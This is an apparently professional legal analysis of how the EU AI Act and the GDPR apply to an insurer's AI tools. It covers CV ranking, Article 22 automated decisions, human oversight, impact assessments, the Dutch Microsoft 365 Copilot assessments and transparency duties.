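The usage policies of large suppliers have tended to restrict these uses without ruling them out. OpenAI's October 2025 policies prohibited inferring emotions at work, but for employment and insurance they prohibited only automating high-stakes decisions without human review. Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI was similar. Terms like these allow a recruiter to rank CVs with the model if a person checks the result, but that check does not change the use's high-risk classification.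 Suppliers often revise their policies, so the insurer should read the current text and keep a dated copy, along with the sales pages for the product it bought.

If the supplier's wording did not rule out recruitment, the supplier is arguably the provider of a high-risk system and the insurer only its deployer. If the supplier clearly excluded recruitment, the insurer becomes the provider as soon as it starts ranking applicants, and it has no right to the supplier's help. The insurer would be unwise to count on being only a deployer, because a supplier that never meant its assistant for recruitment will not have done the conformity assessment.

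The Commission's reading is also open to challenge. Article 3(12) refers to the use that the provider has specified, and the draft in effect treats a provider's silence about a use as specifying it. Taken literally, this would make many general assistants high-risk, although Article 25 assumes that general-purpose systems can fall outside the category. Without this reading, however, a supplier could earn money from employers who rank applicants with its product, yet avoid the high-risk duties by not mentioning that use. This passage is the first to check when the final guidelines appear.

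Meeting the provider's duties is technically difficult for generative tools. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) argues that the AI Act's drafters had predictive software in mind, whose outputs are limited and easy to score. Article 15, for example, requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness, but there is no agreed figure for free text. In the paper's example, a chatbot that evaluates creditworthiness passes its assessment. Three weeks later, the company updates the documents the chatbot retrieves from, and its rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. This does not trigger a new assessment because the model itself has not changed.

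Paul and Nandy turned the requirements into 43 automatic checks and tried them on two company systems. The checks reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit with about 75% less labour. But two systems are a small sample, and a company still has to choose the thresholds and justify them. An insurer with 400 employees would do better to buy a recruitment product whose maker accepts the role of provider, and to forbid staff from using the general assistant to rank applicants.

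### What deployers of high-risk systems must do

Even as a mere deployer of the CV tool, the insurer will have duties of its own under Article 26:

- *Instructions.* It must take technical and organisational measures to use the system as the provider instructs. If the instructions limit the tool to office jobs, the insurer may not use it to select loss adjusters.
- *Oversight.* It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
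- *Input data.* As far as it controls the input, this must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the purpose. An outdated job profile would fail this, and so would scanned CVs that the software can barely read.
- *Monitoring.* It must watch how the system works and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and stop using it.
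- *Incidents.* It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authority.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers not just accidents but also malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. If the insurer's own test showed that the tool systematically marks down women with career breaks, the insurer might have to report that, and it should not wait for an applicant to complain.

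Article 26 also requires the insurer to keep logs, inform workers and applicants, cooperate with the authorities, and use the provider's information in its data protection impact assessment (DPIA). For life insurance, Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as well.

A financial institution, such as an insurer, fulfils its monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. This rule is not limited to financial uses, so it seems to cover the CV tool too. However, it refers only to the monitoring duty, so the insurer may still have to report incidents.

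### Tools already in use, and the GDPR meanwhile

The duties in Article 26 apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, but tools already in use may be exempt for a time. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to systems that were on the market or in service before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly after that date. The European Commission's May draft still gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, when the duties were originally due to start. The cut-off was tied to the start of the duties, so it should now be 2 December 2027, but the insurer should confirm this in the amended article before relying on the later date.

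The exemption is unlikely to last long for software built on a language model. Suppliers replace the underlying model every few months, and a replacement that changes how the tool scores applicants could well count as a significant change in design. An insurer that buys a CV tool in 2026 should therefore have the contract require the supplier to make the tool comply with the high-risk rules by December 2027. The ban on inferring emotions at work has no such delay, so it applies to older tools as well.

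The GDPR already applies to the ranking of applicants. The insurer must follow the GDPR's rules on legal basis, data minimisation, special categories, accuracy, deletion and processor contracts. It must also tell applicants about the ranking and answer them if they ask for their data. Because ranking is profiling, the insurer will normally need a DPIA before it starts, and Article 22 limits how far it may leave the decision to the software.

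EU equality law also covers access to employment, from the job advertisement onwards. If the tool puts women or older applicants at a disadvantage without justification, the rejected applicant can already bring a discrimination claim against the insurer.

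## Automated decisions and human review

Software that ranks job applicants may help an employer decide or may make the decision itself. Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can comply with the AI Act's separate rules on human oversight and still breach Article 22.

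### The three elements of Article 22

The leading judgment is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved. In it the Court of Justice lists three conditions, all of which must hold:

- there is a decision, which can include a measure or the result of a calculation;
- the decision rests solely on automated processing, including profiling;
- it has legal effects for the person or affects them similarly significantly.

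Rejecting a job application meets the third condition. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example, along with the automatic refusal of online credit. The software does not have to be AI. An online form that rejects everyone without a driving licence also makes automated decisions if nobody looks at the answers.

Although Article 22 is worded as a "right", the Court treats it as a prohibition in principle, so it protects applicants even if they never object. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company relying on contract or consent must at least let people ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

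The word "solely" in Article 22 has caused the most doubt. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), whose argument predates *SCHUFA*, calls it debatable how far the article covers decisions that are largely automated. Under the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the UK's reformed law, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports criticism that this wording is ambiguous and encourages companies to add a person for show.

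### When a score is already the decision

In *SCHUFA*, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

The Court disagreed, holding that calculating a score is itself the decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If the score were not the decision, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the agency would not have to explain a decision it had only prepared and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

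The outcome therefore depends on a finding of fact (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judgment sets no percentage above which a company draws "strongly" on a score, and a score that is one factor among several might not count as a decision.

An employer would have a weak argument that *SCHUFA* does not apply to scores it uses internally. It could say that the Court was concerned about a gap in protection when one company produces a score and another acts on it, whereas the insurer is the controller for both the applicant's score and her rejection, and the supplier of the CV tool is only its processor. But the Court first interpreted "decision" broadly and then used the gap to support that reading, and it would be odd if a bank could avoid Article 22 by calculating its own scores.

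Authorities have since applied the rule to companies that act on such scores. In September 2025, the Austrian authority found that the credit agency KSV1870 had unlawfully used fully automated scoring, which led an energy supplier to turn a customer away. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose information.

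### What explanation a person is owed

Anyone subject to an Article 22 decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her as a poor risk. When she asked why, the credit agency sent her information suggesting her credit was very good, and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

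The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. The agency must explain the system even if it is complex.

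If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This suits language models, which have no formula that an applicant could follow. The insurer could resubmit an application with one entry changed, such as two more years of claims experience, and see whether the score rises. It should run each version several times, because a language model can give the same text different scores. Asking the model to explain its own score is quicker but less reliable, because the reasons it gives will be plausible but may have little to do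 with how it arrived at the score. The Court requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied".

### The Hamburg fine

Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to adequately explain automated decisions. According to the authority's report on its fines up to September 2025, *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025), software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When they asked for the reasons, the company did not adequately meet its duties to inform them. It accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked to improve its procedures.

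The authority said that the company had handled the requests badly, but not that the automated refusals were unlawful. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports that Berlin's authority had earlier fined a bank €300,000 over an unexplained automated refusal of a credit card. In both cases the customers wanted to know why they had been refused, and a company that cannot tell them should not automate the decision.

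### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text, lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
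- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

From 2 December 2027, Article 26(2) of the AI Act also requires the insurer to have competent, trained people oversee its high-risk CV tool.

Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person made the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act depends on whether a competent person could intervene. An insurer with a well-trained supervisor who can stop the system can comply with Article 14 while its software rejects applicants in breach of Article 22. If a recruiter decides every case personally, the insurer falls outside Article 22, but it still breaches the AI Act if nobody has taught the recruiter what the scores mean.

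Recruiters have to know why a candidate received a score before they can override it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the Act's requirements into questions for companies, suggests showing them which features influenced the score, or how changes to the CV would alter it. The same kind of information would help the insurer answer an applicant.

### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

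The GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic applies to automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right covers all Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

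It is unclear whether applicants can already use this right under Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponement of the high-risk rules covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not yet apply to Annex III uses. The amended Article 111(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also exempts operators of tools already in use from the whole Act apart from the bans. Read literally, this blocks Article 86 for those tools until their design changes significantly.

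A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that her right doesn't depend on the missing standards that led legislators to postpone companies' duties. The insurer can avoid the dispute by explaining the decision anyway, which takes little effort if the recruiter has noted the reasons.

### Three ways to use the ranking tool

Suppose 300 people apply for a post in the claims department. The insurer could use the CV tool in three ways.

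| Set-up | Does Article 22 apply? | Explanation owed |
|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below a set score | Yes | The logic of the decision, under the GDPR |
| Recruiter sees only the top 20 | Probably, for the other 280 | The logic for the 280; the tool's role for the 20, under Article 86 |
| Recruiter reads all 300 files with an AI summary | Normally not | The tool's role, under Article 86 |

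Automatic rejection meets all three conditions of Article 22, and the exceptions are unlikely to help. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated sifting before it can enter into a contract. But a recruiter who spends five minutes on each application can review 300 in 25 hours, so automation is probably unnecessary at that scale. The Commission's Data Omnibus proposal would allow the contract exception even where a person could make the decision, but it is not yet law. Consent is unlikely to work either, because applicants are hardly freer to refuse than employees.

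The top-20 list is the hard case because a person does choose whom to hire. The insurer could say that the software only sorts the files and that the recruiter, who can scroll down, decides where to stop. Someone reading paper applications in random order might also stop after finding enough good candidates.

If an AI tool ranks 300 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies to the other 280, although the Court of Justice has not decided such a case. Each applicant is the subject of a separate decision, and the woman in 21st place is rejected because of her rank alone, without anyone considering her application. The ranking also evaluates her, which a random order would not do. In *SCHUFA*, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, whereas here a low rank always does. Having the recruiter check a sample of the 280 would help to find faults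 in the tool, but the rest would still not get a human decision.

If the recruiter reads all 300 files, Article 22 normally does not apply, even if each file comes with a summary. It can apply if the recruiter reads only the summaries, or if each summary ends with a recommendation that the recruiter almost always follows.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

These distinctions assume that a person who looks at a file will disagree with the software when it is wrong. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people who chose candidates for 16 occupations in 1,526 scenarios. A simulated AI, whose racial bias the researchers could set, made recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men.

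The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants picked white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, they followed its preferences. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants with a severely biased AI chose its preferred candidates about 90% of the time. The bias could affect even people who thought the recommendations were poor. This is a problem for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on overseers being aware of automation bias. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

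Because the candidates in the experiment were equally good, following the recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie, and no single file would have revealed the bias. The experiment therefore does not show that reviewers miss obvious mistakes. But discrimination in recruitment often consists of biased choices between equally good candidates, and a reviewer who looks at one shortlist at a time cannot see the pattern.

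*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a newer study, reports more favourable results. It scored how fairly shortlists treated men and women, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699. When recruiters chose from those recommendations, the score rose to 0.791, which closed about four-fifths of the gap with recruiters who searched manually without them (0.813). Results were fairest when recruiters reviewed the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

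The two studies differ in the kind of bias, the task and the people, so they do not contradict each other. Recruiters in the 2026 study could look beyond the software's list, which may explain part of the difference in results. This is also a reason to let the insurer's recruiter search all 300 applications instead of receiving 20.

### How much a human reviewer is worth in law

HCAMag cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. Such a policy alone is weak evidence that the reviewers make the decisions. After *SCHUFA*, an authority can ask how often they departed from the software's recommendation, which the company's logs may show.

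A high rate of agreement does not prove that the review is a formality, because recruiters would also agree with a good tool. To tell the difference, the insurer can have recruiters judge a sample of files before they see the score. If they agree with the tool on 75% of those files but on 97% when they see the score first, the score is changing their decisions. The insurer can also mix in invented CVs with deliberately wrong scores and count how many the recruiters catch. For real vacancies, the simplest safeguard is to have recruiters record their own view before they see the score, although this takes back some of the time the tool was meant to save.

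The same test is worth running on the life insurance summaries, where the consequences are more serious. If the words "elevated cardiac risk" in a summary almost always lead the underwriter to refuse cover, the summary could count as the decision under *SCHUFA*. Because it rests on health data, Article 22(4) of the GDPR would then allow it only with suitable safeguards and either the applicant's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Consent to the insurer's use of medical records for underwriting would not obviously cover a decision by software. The insurer should therefore require the underwriter to open the medical reports before refusing anyone or raising the price, and to note which findings justified the decision.

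## Impact assessments under each law

Both laws require some companies to document a tool's risks, and their measures against those risks, before they start using it. One such risk is that a misleading summary decides a life insurance application. Under the GDPR, this document is a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and under the AI Act it is a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The insurer needs a DPIA for both its life insurance tool and its CV tool, but it needs a FRIA only for the life insurance tool.

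### When the GDPR requires a DPIA

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It names three cases that always qualify:

- a systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, on which the company bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- large-scale processing of special categories of data or of data about criminal convictions;
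- large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible places.

The first case covers the CV tool. Its wording does not include "solely", as Article 22 does, so the insurer needs a DPIA even if a recruiter reads all 300 applications. The second case covers the life insurance tool. The GDPR does not define "large scale", but the data protection authorities' guidelines on data protection officers list an insurance company's routine processing of customer data as an example of large-scale processing.

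The data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines on data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) list nine warning signs: scoring people, automated decisions with significant effects, systematic monitoring, sensitive data, large-scale processing, combining datasets, vulnerable people (including employees), new technology, and processing that can prevent someone from using a service or entering a contract. Processing with two of these signs usually needs a DPIA, and one can be enough.

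| Tool | Warning signs | DPIA |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant | Sensitive data in claims files, large scale, new technology | Yes |
| Meeting transcriber | Employees, new technology, possibly monitoring | Yes |
| Website chatbot | Health details that customers volunteer, new technology | Yes |
| CV tool | Scoring, significant decisions | Yes, under Article 35(3) |
| Life insurance summaries | Health data, large scale, possible refusal of a contract | Yes, under Article 35(3) |

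The drafting assistant's other two signs are enough to call for an impact assessment, even if it no longer counts as new technology by the end of 2026.

Each national authority must also publish a list of processing that always needs a DPIA, and these lists differ. The German authorities' list includes AI that processes personal data to steer a conversation with people, such as in customer support, so the chatbot would need a DPIA under that list. The French list includes profiling for personnel management and mentions recruitment algorithms. The Commission's proposed Data Omnibus would replace the national lists with a single EU list.

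Under Article 35(7), a DPIA must at least describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out the measures against those risks. The company must ask its data protection officer for advice if it has one. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. It must review the assessment when the risk changes, which can happen whenever the supplier of an AI tool replaces the model.

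If a high risk remains despite measures to reduce it, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the company to consult the data protection authority before processing the personal data. The authority has eight weeks to respond and can take six more in complex cases.

### Who owes a FRIA

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. Public bodies must do this for all of these uses, as must private companies that provide public services such as education, health care, social services or housing. Other private companies must do it only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

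A town council that ranked applicants with the insurer's CV tool would therefore have to carry out a FRIA, but the insurer does not. Selling compulsory motor cover probably does not make the insurer a provider of public services under Article 27, since the recital's examples are services such as schools and hospitals. This is odd, because losing a job can harm someone as much as paying more for life cover. The difference arose in negotiations. The Parliament's 2023 position would have required nearly every deployer of an Annex III system to carry out a FRIA, but the final text kept the duty for private firms in only a few fields.

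Even without a FRIA, the DPIA for the CV tool has to address bias against applicants, because the data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines interpret "rights and freedoms" in Article 35 of the GDPR to include protection from discrimination. The insurer has to send that DPIA to an authority only if a high risk remains or the authority asks for it, whereas a company that must carry out a FRIA has to notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

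The FRIA duty also starts on 2 December 2027. It applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the assessment when the facts change. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or one the provider has carried out. If the insurer bought a version of the life insurance tool that only sorts documents and is exempt from high-risk status, it would not need a FRIA. It would still need the DPIA, because the tool would process the same medical reports.

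Free online compliance checkers help little with the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 checkers and collected 48 reports on six invented cases. The checkers were fairly consistent on risk classification but covered the FRIA less well. Many reports also did not establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which is needed to determine who must carry out a FRIA.

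### Writing one document for both laws

The original Article 27(4) required the FRIA to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the FRIA requirements, but did not specify how. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council allowed the deployer to refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA, or copy them in.

| What a FRIA must describe | What the insurer can take from its DPIA |
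|---|---|
| The process in which it uses the system | The description of the processing and its purpose |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Usually nothing |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Those whose data it processes, but it must add others, such as relatives who depend on a payout |
| The specific risks of harm to them | The risk assessment, if it goes beyond privacy |
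| Human oversight | The measures, if they say who checks what |
| What it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain | Usually little |

Under the amended Article 27(5), the AI Office must develop a questionnaire, including an automated tool, that lets deployers reuse their DPIA in the same way. The article sets no deadline, but deployers have to submit the completed questionnaire when they notify the authority, so the insurer will need it by December 2027 at the latest. Until then, the insurer can use the six points in the table as headings.

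The joint guidelines on the two laws may confirm that one document is enough. According to Roccia, Gintarė Pažereckaitė of the EDPB said at the Dublin conference that a company that needs a FRIA most likely needs a DPIA too, but that a company that needs a DPIA does not necessarily need a FRIA. The insurer's tools fit this pattern, with five DPIAs and one FRIA. Roccia also describes DPIAs as more general and FRIAs as concerned with specific cases, so the insurer should write the DPIA first and add the FRIA's extra points to it.

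### A short DPIA for the life insurance tool

Suppose the insurer receives 3,000 life insurance applications a year. A shortened DPIA could look like this.

*Purpose.* The tool condenses each application to one page so that underwriters can find the relevant findings faster. It does not recommend a decision.

The tool processes the health questionnaire, doctors' reports and any family history in them. The supplier acts as processor, and only life underwriters have access. The insurer relies on explicit consent or, where one exists, a national insurance law.

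*Necessity.* A tool that only sorted the pages and linked them to the questionnaire would be less intrusive. The insurer must explain why this simpler tool would not save enough time, and should buy it if it cannot justify the more intrusive one.

*Risks and measures.* The GDPR does not prescribe a scale, so the table uses low, medium and high.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Measures | Likelihood afterwards |
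|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary misstates or omits a finding, and the applicant pays more or gets no cover | High | High | Links to the source pages; underwriter reads the reports before refusing or charging more; tests after every model change | Low |
| Medical reports reach people who should not see them | Medium | High | Zero data retention; processing in the EU; access for life underwriters only | Low |
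| People with a disability or a past mental illness get worse terms without an actuarial reason | Medium | High | Pairs of invented files that differ in one diagnosis; yearly comparison of refusals | Medium until the insurer has results |

Severity stays high in all three rows because the measures make harm less likely, but a wrongful refusal is still just as serious for the person refused.

*Remaining risk.* The tests only partly limit the first risk. If a share p of all summaries contains a serious error, the chance that n test files all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With the 50 invented files suggested earlier, this chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 5.8%, so a perfect test result is compatible with around 175 faulty summaries a year. With 300 files, the limit falls to about 1%, or 30 summaries a year. The insurer could have underwriters read the first 300 real applications in full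 alongside the summaries. This would take about five weeks and would also show how well the tool handles real doctors' letters.

Reading the reports before a refusal also does not catch a summary that omits a serious illness and leads the underwriter to accept the applicant at the normal price. The applicant benefits from this mistake until the family makes a claim and the insurer accuses the applicant of having concealed the illness. The insurer should therefore keep the original reports with the policy as proof of what the applicant disclosed.

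On these assumptions, the insurer could start with a trial and record the remaining risk as medium. If the paired files showed that a history of depression worsened the summaries for no good reason, and the supplier could not correct this, the risk would be high and the insurer would have to consult the authority or drop the tool.

### The Dutch assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Few companies can examine an AI supplier as closely as a government can. In the Netherlands, two public-sector buyers had the consultancy Privacy Company assess Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant much like the insurer's drafting tool. The buyers were SLM Rijk, which manages the central government's contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions.

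The first results appeared in December 2024. PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risks to Microsoft Copilot mapped out* (2025) lists the four high risks in the government's assessment, which also found six low ones:

- People could not properly exercise their right of access, because requests for the data that Microsoft collects to run the service produced no clear answers.
- Organisations lost control over personal data, because Microsoft was not open about that collection.
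- Someone might re-identify pseudonymised data, because nobody outside Microsoft knew how long it kept them.
- Copilot's answers could contain wrong personal data and so cause people economic or social harm.

SURF's assessment for education also found four high risks, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government organisations, concluded that they could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR. Small trials could continue if they involved no banned or high-risk uses.

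SLM Rijk had also begun a fundamental rights assessment (FRIA), although the AI Act does not require one for Copilot. It stopped the assessment because the Dutch method did not suit a general-purpose system. This supports Roccia's distinction, since a FRIA identifies who could be harmed by a particular use, and an office assistant has hundreds of uses.

Microsoft answered in a letter that Belghmidi reproduces in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*. It promised to keep diagnostic data for at most 18 months, except for security and legal purposes, to describe more precisely what service data it collects, and to publish a guide to reading the answers to access requests. On accuracy, it promised mainly to hold discussions and investigate options. De Ranitz writes in *Microsoft Update* that Microsoft carried out its measures before the 4 April 2025 deadline and that they would benefit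 all its commercial customers.

Privacy Company then repeated the assessment for SURF. Its summary, *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), reports no remaining high risks, two medium risks and nine low ones. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in answers and the retention of diagnostic data. Microsoft had capped the previously unknown retention period at 18 months, but the assessors considered that excessive.

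PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025) reports that the assessors intercepted Copilot's network traffic and found 208 types of telemetry event, which are automatic reports about how people use the software. When they asked Copilot about international data transfers, it suggested five recent papers with different titles but cited the same article in the test folder as the source for all of them. The assessors also criticised a new filter for "workplace harms", which Microsoft had documented in four sentences.

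| Date | Ratings | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, government | 4 high, 6 low | Do not use it yet |
| September 2025, education | 2 medium, 9 low | Limited use, after precautions |
| May 2026, government and education | 2 medium | Unchanged |

The last row concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot. Kimmijser (2026) reports in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that SLM Rijk and SURF confirmed their earlier findings and that the same two medium risks remained. Microsoft maintains that both points comply with the GDPR because users are supposed to check the answers and the diagnostic data contain no customer data. Kuipers (2026) reports in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* that the University of Twente announced a trial with 250 employees in September 2026, although SURF still saw some privacy risks.

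### What another company can take from them

The Dutch assessments are most useful to the insurer for their facts about Microsoft. A firm with 400 employees is unlikely to intercept network traffic or persuade Microsoft to limit data retention. But it can cite the Dutch findings in its own DPIA, adopt the recommended settings, such as blocking access to Bing, and ask Microsoft what has changed since.

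An insurer cannot adopt Privacy Company's risk ratings as its own. Privacy Company stresses that the low risks are low only if the institutions take the recommended measures. An insurer that leaves web search on, or lets every clerk open the personnel folder, faces higher risks with the same software. Privacy Company also warned that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little.

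The assessments also have a narrow scope. The September 2025 update covered a paid education licence for adults. The government's assessment assumed the contract that the Dutch state had negotiated, and it was finished before Microsoft made Anthropic a subcontractor for Copilot in January 2026. No university or ministry assessed a clerk's use of Copilot on a fire claim that includes a child's medical note.

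In the slides *Balancing big tech demands, community & values*, SURF describes its DPIA as advice and leaves the final responsibility with each member institution. This follows from Article 35 of the GDPR, which places the duty to carry out the assessment on the controller. The article does allow one assessment to cover a set of similar operations with similar risks, so the insurer could write a single DPIA for claims letters in its motor and home departments, but a Dutch university's work is too different from the insurer's for one assessment to cover both.

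Denmark's agency for public finance and management, Økonomistyrelsen, assessed Copilot in its *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026). The assessment is 245 pages long, and its second version came less than three months after the first. The insurer does not need one that long and can start from a template. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025), intended for public bodies, broadly follows the Irish authority's sample. A supplier's template is convenient for describing the product, but the insurer should write the section on risks itself, starting with the folders its own staff can open.

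## Telling people that AI is used

The insurer keeps its impact assessments mostly internal. Applicants, customers and staff learn about its AI tools from notices, and the rules differ on who must give a notice and what it must contain.

| Rule | Who must inform | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller | People whose data it uses: purpose, legal basis, recipients, storage period, rights |
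| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider | People dealing directly with an AI system: that it is one |
| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider | Anyone who checks content with a detection tool: that AI generated or altered it |
| AI Act, Article 50(3) | Deployer | People exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation: that it is running |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Deployer | The audience of deep fakes and some published texts: that AI generated or altered them |
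| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Employer as deployer | Workers and their representatives: that a high-risk system will be used on these workers |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | Deployer | People about whom an Annex III system decides or helps to decide: that they are subject to it |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The two duties in Article 26 start on 2 December 2027.

### Privacy notices

When the insurer collects data from a person, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to inform that person at the time. Article 14 applies when the data comes from another source. For example, the insurer knows that the baker's son has asthma only because his mother enclosed a doctor's note. The insurer must then inform the person and also say where it got the data, normally within a month, unless the person already has the information or informing them would take disproportionate effort.

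Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR don't mention AI by name. If software alone makes a decision covered by Article 22, the notice must disclose this and explain the logic and the consequences. For its other AI tools, the insurer must still state why it uses personal data and who receives it. A processor counts as a recipient, so the notice must identify the supplier of the drafting assistant by name or by category. In their 2018 guidelines on transparency, the data protection authorities added that a company's use of data should not take people by surprise. The insurer could write: "We use an AI assistant to draft letters about claims. Our supplier processes your file for this on our instructions."

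When the insurer introduces a tool after collecting the data, it must inform people beforehand only if the purpose changes. A drafting assistant serves the original purpose of settling the claim, but it adds a recipient of the data. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company should bring important changes to people's attention, for example by email, and not just replace the text on its website.

The meeting transcriber does not converse with anyone, so it falls outside Article 50(1) of the AI Act. Only the GDPR protects the guests, and the insurer should put the privacy information in the meeting invitation.

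### Four cases under Article 50

The main official reading of Article 50 is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). This is the final text, dated 20 July, though it does not bind the courts. Applied to four everyday cases, it gives these results:

| Case | Must the audience be told? | By whom | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
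| A clerk checks and sends a reply that AI drafted | No | Nobody | Outside Article 50(1) and (4) |
| Customers use the website chatbot | Yes | The provider, which may be the insurer | Article 50(1) |
| An editor checks an AI-written blog article on flood protection | No, if the review is genuine and someone takes editorial responsibility | Otherwise the insurer as deployer | Article 50(4), second subparagraph |
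| A training video uses a clone of the head of claims' voice | Yes | The insurer as deployer | Article 50(4), first subparagraph |

Article 50(1) of the AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people. It does not apply when a clerk uses an AI assistant to write to the baker, because the baker is dealing with the clerk. The letter is private correspondence, so it is not a "published" text under Article 50(4).

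This result depends on the clerk reading the draft. The European Commission warns that companies must not avoid disclosure merely because a human could review the messages. If software sends the replies and clerks can only step in, the company must tell customers that AI is used. The same should apply if a clerk approves drafts in bulk without reading them. An AI agent that handles correspondence on its own must disclose that it is an AI and whom it represents, for instance in a label at the top of the email.

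Providers need not tell people that they are interacting with AI if this is obvious, but the European Commission limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. It covers an internal assistant for trained staff, so the drafting assistant needs no banner. It does not cover a chatbot that any customer can open, because some customers are children, elderly or unfamiliar with AI.

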